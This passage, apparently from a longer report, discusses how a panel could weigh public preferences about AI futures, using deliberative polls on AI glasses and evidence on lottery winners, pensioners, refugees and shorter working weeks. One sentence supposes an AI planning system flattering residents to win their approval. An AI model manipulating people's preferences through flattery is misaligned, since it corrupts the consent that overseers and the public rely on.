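Suppose that of 1,000 people, 600 prefer paid work and 400 prefer the AI plan. The panel asks everyone to give a reason for their preference and decides to ignore those who can't, who make up half of each group. If the panel applies this rule only to supporters of paid work, 300 of them remain against 400 supporters of the AI plan, who now appear to have a 57% majority. If it applies the rule to both sides, 300 remain against 200, and paid work keeps its original 60%.

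Hardship can make people enthusiastic about an AI future, as it does the worker who hates her manager. Others may like it because it is new. An engineer with shares in an AI company and a mayor whose town depends on taxes from a data centre both have a financial stake. All these people's answers deserve the same scrutiny as those of a carpenter who might lose his trade.

A panel can question enthusiasts as closely as it questions people who prefer the present. It can ask whether they would still want a jobless society if they had a job they liked, whether they would vote to keep it after living in one for twenty years, and which of their hopes for it depend on things unrelated to AI, such as a better manager. The panel should choose its questions, and decide what would count as a bad answer, before it knows which side has more supporters.

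### Asking again after discussion

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then repeat the survey. In November 2025, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one with 319 American adults about AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups online and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. The figures below come from the lab's report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

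| View | Share agreeing before | Share agreeing after |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on my life | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| I should control when the AI is active, and it should record only when I tell it to | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| The same, ten years from now, when AI glasses are common | 74.1% | 82.6% |
| The AI should always be active and decide for itself when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| The same, ten years from now, when AI glasses are common | 21.8% | 16.2% |
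| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% |

After discussion, participants thought better of AI but were more determined to control it. Opposition to letting the AI decide when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. So discussion doesn't simply reduce people's reluctance, and someone who hopes it will produce consent to an AI future may be disappointed.

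Asking people to imagine that the glasses were already common made little difference. After the discussions, support for letting the AI decide when to record was about 16% whether they were asked about the present or ten years from now. Participants may have had a settled view about control, or the imagined future may have been too sketchy to influence them.

Some of the changes are smaller than they look. Support for government decisions rose by 7.3 points, but the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell by 7.4 points. People who had no opinion before the event had formed one, which is different from changing their minds. The average rating of the idea barely moved, and chance could easily explain the difference.

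The event also left participants with some large gaps in their knowledge. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, but only 47.2% knew afterwards how AI models learn, up from 40.0%. One in five participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Meta, which sells AI glasses, helped organise the event, although an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials.

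The researchers had a control group, but their report compares it with the participants only before the event, so some of the later changes might have happened anyway. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares the results for 202 participants from across the United States, who deliberated in October 2025, with those for a control group of 273. This makes it easier to separate the effect of discussion from that of the month's news.

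People in a discussion may also follow one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that the support people express in discussion strongly predicts how the group's opinion later shifts. The link is stronger when they justify their views well, but no stronger when their arguments are new. The effect of justification is an encouraging sign that reasons matter, but the findings also suggest that a panel should look at what people said as well as how they voted afterwards.

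In an earlier forum on chatbots, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who used AI and people who didn't generally moved towards each other's views after discussion. Because the users moved too, the change is harder to attribute simply to non-users' unfamiliarity with the technology.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. In the Stanford forums, 77.2% of Nigerian participants in 2024 said before discussion that AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% of Americans in 2025. These figures don't show that hardship explains the Nigerians' enthusiasm or that comfort explains the Americans' doubts, and the two forums were about different kinds of AI. The share rose after discussion in both countries, to 88.7% in Nigeria and 47.2% in the United States.

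Discussion can also reveal the conditions people attach to their answers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum with 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. So at least some of their reluctance was about the risks, rather than about using agents at all.

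Asking again works best when people lack facts that somebody can supply. These forums covered products and rules that exist or soon will, but nobody can tell a panel what life after AGI is like.

### Temporary arrangements

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best future would look like. He thinks committing now to one vision of it would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards a very good future. Such a society would probably keep many possible futures open and make major decisions through careful reflection.

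One of MacAskill's proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) is to make commitments explicitly temporary. New laws and institutions would lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renewed them. The period could also depend on how much computation had taken place, which would make sense if AI compressed a century of change into a few years. MacAskill is particularly worried that AGI might make it possible to enforce a commitment indefinitely.

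The idea is old. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

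With an expiry date, supporters of AI planning have to win a vote to keep it, whereas under an ordinary law, residents who dislike it have to win a vote to end it, with status quo bias working against them. Residents may still see the AI as the normal arrangement when the law expires, so it is better to switch it off for a while before the vote, as Stockholm did with its congestion charges.

An expiry date is useless if, by then, nobody can manage without the arrangement. If a town's planning officers have retired and nobody has trained new ones, residents will have to renew the AI's powers even if they don't want to. To keep the choice open, the town could have people decide one application in ten throughout the trial, and set aside enough money to hire more officers if residents voted to end it.

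### When a trial forms the preference it tests

Even if a town can go back, living under the arrangement may change what residents want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most when their original preferences were weak or uncertain, as most people's preferences about AI futures probably are. Even asking people what they want can shape their answers. No trial can therefore reveal a preexisting preference without affecting it.

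A town council could still find out whether residents merely favour whatever they had last. Suppose twenty towns try two ways of making planning decisions, AI and citizens' juries, for two years each. Ten randomly chosen towns start with AI, and the other ten with juries. After four years, everyone says which they prefer. If 65% prefer AI in the towns that had it last but 35% do in the towns that had it first, the order strongly affected the answers. If the figures are 62% and 58%, the order made little difference.

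The second result would be much better evidence for AI planning, but it would not prove that AI planning was better. All the residents would have lived under it for two years, which might have changed them in the same way. The experiment also could not test a lifespan of several centuries, or any arrangement that takes a generation to show its effects.

Since some influence is unavoidable, the kind of influence matters. Kanwal and Tran want to govern how AI systems change people's preferences, so that the changes rest on knowledge, leave room for reflection and don't come from manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Some cases are still clear. Residents who come to approve of AI planning because they inspected a hundred of its decisions have a good reason for the change. If they approve because the AI flattered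 them whenever they used it, their approval should count for little as evidence.

### A veto on steps that nobody can undo

A panel doesn't always have to decide how far a preference is conditioned. Suppose a country requires a two-thirds majority for any irreversible step. In the three-version poll, support for the AI plan ranges from 38% to 56%, so it falls short whichever version the panel prefers, and the country should not adopt the plan permanently. Support for paid work never reaches two-thirds either, so the country should not guarantee a job-based society forever.

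The poll doesn't settle whether to hold a trial, because people who prefer paid work may still want to learn about the alternative. A trial could need only a simple majority if people really could go back afterwards. Applying the higher threshold only to a permanent change protects people like Marta from a permanent loss without letting them stop everyone else from finding out whether Marta's group is right.

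Delay can also do permanent harm. If a treatment against ageing worked, for example, some people would die during the delay who could have lived longer with it. A veto that ignored such losses would make the rules favour the status quo.

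## A full worked case: attachment to paid work

The 55-year-old carpenter, who would have to live to 105 to gain from the move to a jobless society, thinks such a society would be bad for anybody. In the invented poll, 62% of people chose paid work when their country already had it. A panel judging the carpenter's view has far more evidence than it would have about AI rule or a life of several centuries, because millions of people already live without a job. Some won a lottery, some lost their jobs, and many have retired.

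The carpenter may fear that people without wages would be poor. He may also think they would lose the routine and company of a job, lose other people's respect, or no longer be needed. A government could prevent the poverty by paying everyone an income, but it is much harder to see what it could do for people nobody needs. The panel should therefore weigh each reason separately.

### Working without needing the money

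American pollsters have asked for decades whether people would go on working if they no longer needed the money. In 1955, about 80% said they would. *Would You Work If You Won the Lottery?* (Highhouse, Zickar and Yankelevich, 2010) extended the series to 2006. According to *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?* (2011), the share was about 72% around 1980, fell until 1994, and then stayed near two-thirds.

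The figure also varies with the wording and the country. Lyons reports in *$10 Million Question* that 55% of American workers told Gallup they would keep working after winning $10 million. By 2013 the share was two-thirds, according to The Washington Times (2013). In a national survey cited by Brookings, 70% said they would keep working if they had enough to live as comfortably as they liked. In both 1981 and 1993, about 90% of workers in Israel said they would keep working, according to the website For Work / Against Work.

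Most workers evidently believe they get something from work besides wages. But the fall in the American figure suggests that their attachment to work depends partly on circumstances. *To work or not to work* links the declining importance of work in Western countries to shorter hours and a growing leisure culture. If people care less about work once they have more free time, they might care less still if nobody had a job.

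The lottery question is a limited guide to AI futures because only the winner stops needing a wage. Her friends still work, and she can go back to work whenever she likes. Someone could want that freedom for herself and still reject a society with no jobs to go back to. This may be why the Collective Intelligence Project's survey found more support for guaranteed jobs than for guaranteed incomes.

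A pollster can learn more by asking the same person both questions. If the carpenter would retire the day after a lottery win but opposes the AI plan, he is probably not attached to his job. He may doubt that the government would keep paying him, or worry about what other people would do all day. If he would keep making furniture after the win, he is attached to something in the work. The pollster can then ask whether he would still do it if nobody paid him.

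### What winners and cash recipients do

Most real lottery winners do keep working. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed 117 people who had jobs when they won in Ohio or Iowa. Their average prize was $3.63 million, and 85.5% of them kept working in some form. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million wrote that the money would not affect his work habits.

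Larger prizes led more people to quit, but among people who won a lot, those who considered work central to life were less likely to quit. Only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, however. Arvey and colleagues also measured attitudes to work only after the win, so some people may have decided that work was unimportant after they quit. In one earlier survey by the sociologist Roy Kaplan, nearly 80% of people who won $1 million quit, while in another only 11% of winners did.

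Swedish records provide much better evidence. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official registers to track the earnings of lottery players whose winnings differed only by chance. For every million kronor (about $140,000) won, yearly earnings fell by about 5.5%, working time fell by 1.3 hours a week, and the likelihood of having a job fell by 2 percentage points. The fall in earnings lasted more than ten years. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* also found that Dutch winners cut their hours but seldom stopped working.

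A million kronor was not enough to retire on. The average player was 48.6 years old, about 16 years from the usual retirement age, so the prize would have replaced roughly two-fifths of an average after-tax income until then. But winners cut their working week by only about 4%. They could have bought much more free time and chose not to, perhaps because they liked their jobs, but perhaps because they preferred a better car or a larger pension.

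In the United States, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. In results published in 2024, Eva Vivalt and her colleagues estimated that the larger payments made people 2 percentage points less likely to work and reduced their working week by about 1.3 hours. Most of the freed time went to leisure. Recipients felt less stressed in the first year, but this improvement disappeared by the second.

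The recipients knew the payments would stop, so quitting a job would have been risky. The trial therefore shows little about how they would behave with a permanent income. It does count against the prediction that people would quit work as soon as they had some money, and against the hope that money alone would make them happier in the long run.

### What a job provides besides wages

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but library loans fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free. Jahoda later argued that a job has hidden functions that people notice only when they lose it. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them an identity and keeps them active.

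The psychologist David Fryer disagreed. Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues explain in *A shorter working week for everyone* that he thought the loss of these functions did not fully account for the harm, because unemployed people also lose control over their lives. A man in Marienthal who couldn't buy shoes for his children might have stopped reading because he was in despair, not because he had lost the routine of factory work.

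The two explanations lead to different predictions about an AI future. If Fryer is right, a generous and secure income would prevent much of the harm, because people could plan their lives again. If Jahoda is right, people with plenty of money could still spend their days aimlessly unless something replaced the job.

A third possibility is that jobless people are unhappy because everyone expects them to have a job. A society that needs most adults to work has good reason to look down on people who could work and don't. If AI did the work, that reason would disappear, and the expectation might slowly fade. So the panel should look for jobless people whom nobody expects to work. If they are doing well, the expectation was probably causing much of the harm. If they are still unhappy, a job may be meeting a need that would remain after scarcity ended.

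### Unemployed people who become pensioners

Retirement comes close to this test. An unemployed man who starts drawing a pension at 62 still has no job, and his days may be much the same as before, but people stop expecting him to look for work. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) used a long-running German survey to track such people's life satisfaction as they retired.

In their 2011 working paper, Hetschko and colleagues followed 696 long-term unemployed people. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average satisfaction rose from 6.12 in the year before retirement to 6.47 in the year after. People who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. Among men, the gain from leaving unemployment was 0.41 points after allowing for changes in health, income and other circumstances. Among women it was close to zero, except perhaps for those who had also been unemployed earlier in life.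 Hetschko and colleagues later found that the gain was larger when people had no choice about when to retire, so it probably didn't arise because people chose to retire when their lives were already improving.

This is strong evidence that the expectation causes some of the harm. People who retired from jobs lost their routine, colleagues and shared purpose all at once, yet on average they were no less satisfied afterwards. Either these things matter less than Jahoda thought, or free time made up for losing them.

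Even after retirement, the people who had been unemployed were about 0.7 points less satisfied than the others. Neither group had a job by then, so the remaining gap must come from something else, such as the first group's lower incomes and poorer health.

Other research described in the working paper supports the same conclusion. In Britain, the gap in happiness between unemployed people and people in work is smaller in regions where more people are unemployed. The gap in satisfaction is also smaller in places with a weaker work ethic. In one study, long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, because they spent more of it on things they enjoyed, but they were much less satisfied with their lives. They seem to have been judging themselves by a standard they were failing to meet.

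Still, a pensioner who is asked what he does can say what he used to do. He has paid his contributions, and many of his friends have stopped working too. A woman of 25 who never expected to have a job would have the company of other jobless people but no working life to look back on.

### One day of work a week

If the routine and company people get from a job were proportional to the hours they worked, a person who worked one day a week would get only a small part of the benefit. Kamerāde and colleagues tested something close to this using records from 2009 to 2018 for 84,993 British people of working age. They compared each person's mental health, on a scale from 0 to 36, in years with and without a job.

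| Change | Gain among men | Gain among women |
|---|---|---|
| From unemployment to 1–8 hours a week | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| From unemployment to 36–40 hours a week | 1.78 | 1.16 |

A single day's work was therefore associated with about 60% of the full-time gain for men and 80% for women. But men who had been out of the labour force because of illness or family duties showed no clear gain until they worked more than 32 hours a week. Women's life satisfaction, unlike their mental health, hardly changed with their hours.

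The result is hard to explain if people need a job to fill the week. It fits better with the idea that even a small job lets people say they work, but it also fits the idea that people need a little regular contact and purpose, and that eight hours are enough. If the first explanation is right, people in a jobless society would do well with no work at all, while under the second they would still need something like the eight hours, though perhaps not for a wage.

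### Work and cash in a refugee camp

The best evidence for a lasting need comes from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, few of whom had jobs. They are not allowed to take formal work and can rarely leave their camps to find informal work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 of them into three groups. One group received paid work, another received the same value in cash each week, and a control group received neither.

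Work improved the refugees' well-being substantially more than cash did, and cash alone did not improve it at all, according to IPA's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*. Of the people given work, 66% were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

The refugees can't have been unhappy merely because all their neighbours had jobs and they did not. They were also poor, yet many were willing to work for nothing. The experiment counts against the view that attachment to work is only a social norm, and shows that at least some of the benefit of work doesn't depend on wages.

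But people may keep a norm after leaving the society that taught it to them. The benefits were greatest among men, many of whom may have grown up believing that a man should provide for his family, and the German pensioners showed a similar difference between the sexes. Refugees may also have offered to work for free in the hope of a paid job later. And because a camp offers very little else to do, a job may benefit someone confined there much more than someone with money, freedom to travel and other things to do.

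Together, the findings suggest that the loss of respect comes mostly from a norm, while the wish to do something purposeful with other people is closer to a lasting need. There is much less evidence about whether that activity has to be paid.

### Reversing the working week

We can now apply the reversal test to the carpenter's view. The parameter is how many hours of paid work an ordinary adult must do each week to live decently. Suppose it is 38. The carpenter thinks zero would be bad, so the pollster asks about smaller changes in both directions.

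He will almost certainly reject 48 hours. If he would welcome 28 at the same pay, he passes the test, because he is not defending his present hours. Many people would probably give this answer. Full-time workers in industrial countries once worked about sixty hours a week, and few people today want to go back to that.

If he rejects both 28 and 48, he has to explain why 38 is best. He could appeal to research on health, but it doesn't point to one number:

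- Kamerāde and colleagues found no number of hours up to 48 at which British workers' mental health was clearly best.
- Niu, Li and Xia (2024), in *How does working time impact perceived mental disorders?*, found that mental health in China was best at about 48.7 hours.
- *Working Hours, Sleep Disturbance and Self-Assessed Health in Men and Women*, which covers 30 European countries, found slightly worse health among people working less than 31 hours and clearly worse health above 50. But people in poor health may work less because they are ill.
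- *Changes in the Association between European Workers’ Employment Conditions and Employee Well-Being* found that in 2005 and 2010 people with shorter hours were better off, but by 2015 people working 20 to 35 hours were worse off than those working 36 to 45.

The best amount of paid work seems to depend on the country, the year and the kind of jobs that part-time workers can get. It would be a remarkable coincidence if it always matched the amount that local people worked.

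Trials of a four-day week suggest that 38 hours is too many. In 2025 Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and their colleagues reported on 2,896 employees whose organisations had cut working time without cutting pay. After six months the employees were less burnt out, more satisfied with their jobs and in better mental and physical health. The Portugal News (2025) reports that 285 workers at 12 other firms served as a comparison group, and that people who cut their week by at least eight hours benefited most.

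The firms had volunteered, and firms that expect a shorter week to work well are more likely to try it. Fleming (2026), in *Reduce or Compress?*, avoids this problem with a representative sample of British workers. Fleming finds that people do better on shorter hours, but that women's well-being falls when they work the same hours in fewer days. So a shorter week seems to help because people work less, not only because the weekend is longer. Fleming also notes that workers became more satisfied with their jobs and their leisure when governments shortened the standard week by law.

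A double reversal leads to the same conclusion. Suppose crop failures are about to raise the necessary working week from 38 hours to 48, but new machines keep it at 38. Years later the harvests recover, and with the machines still running, the necessary week will fall to 28 hours. Hardly anyone would break the machines to keep it at 38.

None of this shows that zero hours would be good. Suppose the carpenter accepts 28 hours, then 18, then 8, but refuses to go further. The reversal test does not undermine that refusal. He can't be defending the status quo, since hardly any adult can live on eight hours' work today. He also has some evidence, because the British records show a large difference between no work and a little, and only small differences after that.

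Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that a society short of work should share it out, and they mention the economist John Maynard Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week. The panel should add this option to its list, since the poll offered only full-time jobs or none. Sharing work also has an advantage during the transition. If AI ends one occupation at a time, the first people to lose their jobs will live among neighbours who still work and expect others to. Reducing everyone's hours together would avoid putting any group in that position.

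But shared work could become a pretence. If machines can do the remaining eight hours better and more cheaply, people would be working only because it is good for them. A man might enjoy a day at the bakery as long as the town needs him to bake its bread, and find it humiliating once he learns that a machine next door could do the job.

### A carpenter and someone who never had a job

The carpenter has worked for forty years and may be unable to imagine a good life without work. Lena, who grew up after the change, has never met anyone with a job. She might see having to serve an employer in order to eat much as we see serfdom. Each has adapted to a different world, so the panel can't settle the matter by siding with one of them.

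Norms about work have differed just as much in the past. Aristotle thought that working for pay degraded the mind. Free men in Athens could hold that opinion because slaves did much of the work, so Athens is not a model of a just society. But it shows that people can grow up without admiring employment.

Pensioners come closest to seeing both sides, because they remember having a job and now live without one. In the German survey, they were as satisfied as before. This is some reason to doubt the carpenter's prediction of misery, at least for people who have already had a career.

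Lena's reasons for approving matter more than the fact that she approves. The carpenter can agree with her today if she is glad that nobody has to leave a sick child to go to work, or spend thirty years in a job that ruins their back. But if she is glad that no one has ever depended on her, he may think she has lost something without noticing. Her contentment can't show that he is wrong, because someone who had never been needed might well not miss being needed.

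### The goods of work without a wage

To decide what Lena lacks, the panel needs a list of what work is good for. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog give one in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016). They argue that work can give people four things besides an income: excellence at something, a way of contributing to society, a community, and recognition from others. Most adults, they argue, spend so much of their time at work that people who can't find these goods there have little chance of finding them elsewhere. They don't claim that only a job can provide them.

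That argument depends on how people spend their time now. A jobless society would remove the obstacle, because people would have the whole week for other things. They might then have the real freedom to obtain some goods but not others, so each good has to be considered separately.

Community looks easiest to provide. Choirs, sports clubs and religious congregations already bring people together without paying them. A job has the advantage that a shy man meets his colleagues even when he doesn't feel like going out. A town could partly replace this with groups that expect people to turn up, such as a volunteer fire crew, where others notice if someone is missing.

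Excellence takes practice, and people would have more time to practice. The carpenter could keep making furniture without having to rush a chair for a waiting customer. But he might struggle to find apprentices and care less about his skill when machines could surpass it. Chess players have faced the second problem since the 1990s, when a computer first beat the world champion in a match, and millions of people still play.

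Recognition would probably change the most. Today people often respect someone for her occupation before they know anything else about her. If nobody had an occupation, they would have to find other reasons for respect, as schoolchildren and pensioners already do. Those reasons might be no fairer, and a society that ranked people by their looks or ancestors would be worse than one that ranked them by their jobs.

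Contribution is the hardest to replace. The carpenter can still give a neighbour a table as a present, but the neighbour no longer needs him to make it, because the neighbour could get an equally good one in an hour. Paying the carpenter a wage would not change this, so the loss of contribution is an objection to any world that doesn't need human work.

### Lives in which nobody has to be useful

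The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people because employers have too much power over them, many jobs are insecure, the rewards are unfairly shared, and work takes over the rest of life. He thinks competition makes these faults very hard to correct from within. A worker who loves her job is still subject to a system that treats others badly, and she could lose the job tomorrow.

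Danaher is more worried about what automation would do outside work. If machines also solved our scientific and moral problems, people might no longer be able to make a difference to the world, and might become passive. He favors a society in which people pursue skill and friendship through games, broadly defined to include crafts and many virtual worlds. People value games for the effort involved, so it doesn't matter that a machine could get the result more quickly.

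Bernard Suits had described a similar utopia in *The Grasshopper* (1978) and noticed a difficulty with it. One of its inhabitants gets bored and decides to build houses, although machines can produce them instantly, so carpentry is a kind of sport for him. Suits imagines that such people would eventually find a life of games worthless. They would persuade themselves that handmade houses were better than machine-made ones, and ban the machines so that they could be useful again.

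Bostrom points out in *Deep Utopia* that technology could make much more than jobs unnecessary. A drug could replace exercise, a machine could choose presents better than a friend, and a robot might be a more skilful parent. People who plan to spend their free time on such things might find they have no practical reason to do them.

He suggests several things that could still make life good. People could have great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things that are worthwhile in themselves. They could set goals that rule out using machines, as mountaineers do when they refuse a helicopter. They could also have purposes that come from other people. For example, if your grandmother wants you to visit her, a robot can't go in your place.

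Critics think something would still be missing. In *Behind Our Anxiety, the Fear of Being Unneeded* (2016), the Dalai Lama and Arthur Brooks argue that people have a deep need to be useful to others, and that many in rich countries suffer because they feel superfluous. They cite research in which older people who didn't feel useful were nearly three times as likely to die early as those who did. Illness could explain part of this, since a person who is already dying can do less for others.

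The grandmother's wish is a partial answer to this worry, because her need for her grandchild is real. But it can't replace everything the carpenter has now. Paid work lets even a lonely man with no grandmother to visit be needed, since strangers can need his labour without liking him. People who are bad at friendship may therefore lose the most when usefulness no longer comes with a job.

But critics can exaggerate how much anyone is needed today. If the carpenter retired, his customers would go to another carpenter. And in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, only about two-thirds of respondents said that their job made a meaningful contribution to the world. A society without paid work would take away something valuable, but only from people whose jobs had made them useful.

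There is also a moral limit on how much the wish to be useful can count. People need a doctor only because they are ill. If a cheap vaccine would end the disease she treats, she may be sad to lose her calling, but she can't ask her patients to stay ill so that she can keep it. Similarly, the carpenter can regret that everyone already has a table, but that regret can't justify keeping anyone without one.

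### How much each part should count

The table gives a judgment of how much weight each part of the attachment to paid work deserves as a reason against a jobless society. These weights would change with better evidence.

| What people want to keep | Weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A living | None once the income is secure, full weight until then | A wage is a means to a living, and people may be right to doubt a government's promise |
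| The respect that goes with having a job | Little in the long run, a good deal during the transition | Unemployed men grew more satisfied when people stopped expecting them to work |
| Routine, company and activity | A great deal as a need, little as a reason for wages | Refugees gained from work and not from cash, and many would have worked unpaid |
| Skill at a craft | Moderate | People can practise without pay, but some trades might not survive |
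| Being useful to others | A great deal, though it can't justify leaving people in want | Nobody has shown what could replace it for people with few close ties |
| A week of about 38 hours | None | Research points to no single best number, and people in trials of a shorter week did better |

The panel can use these weights to ask better questions. Suppose 620 of 1,000 people choose paid work. When the pollster asks what would change their minds, 210 say they would accept the AI plan if courts guaranteed the payments. Another 110 would accept it if nobody looked down on people without jobs, and 140 if their town had workshops and clubs that relied on them to turn up. The remaining 160 would refuse in any case, mostly because they want to be useful.

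Reporting that only 16% of the public want to keep paid work would be dishonest. The other 460 people agreed only on conditions that no government has yet met. The panel should report those conditions and advise the government to meet them before it asks anyone to give up a job. It should also ask the 380 supporters of the AI plan what would change their minds. Suppose 250 of them would withdraw their support if their own children grew up listless. Then most people on each side would have attached conditions to their answer.

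The 160 should not be able to stop other people from working less, since nobody has to give up useful work when a neighbour takes Fridays off. Their objection is much stronger against a step that would end human work permanently, such as letting every trade die out until no one could teach it. The government could begin with a shorter week for everybody, keep training people in the trades, and put off deciding about the last eight hours until it knew more.

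### Other people still at work

Everyone in these studies depended on somebody else's labour. A lottery winner who quits can still eat because farmers and drivers keep working. Charities and governments supply the refugees' food. German pensioners draw their income from younger workers' contributions, and some pensioners look after grandchildren so that the parents can work.

This could make life without a job look worse than it would be in a jobless society, where a man's friends would be free on a Tuesday morning too and nobody would expect him to look for work.

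It could also make such a life look better than it would be. The pensioner can enjoy doing nothing useful partly because he has already done his share, and partly because many people around him still work and tell him about it. Nobody knows how a whole population would fare if no one had ever done useful work and there was none left to do.

Paying an entire town would not be enough to show how people would feel about paid work if nobody's work were needed. In the 1970s, the Canadian government guaranteed a minimum income to everyone in the small town of Dauphin, Manitoba. The economist Evelyn Forget later found that hospital stays there fell by 8.5% compared with similar places. But the payments only topped up low incomes, and most residents kept their jobs. Even if a more generous trial let everyone in a town stop working, they would know that people elsewhere were still growing their food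 and that their old jobs might be waiting when the money ran out.
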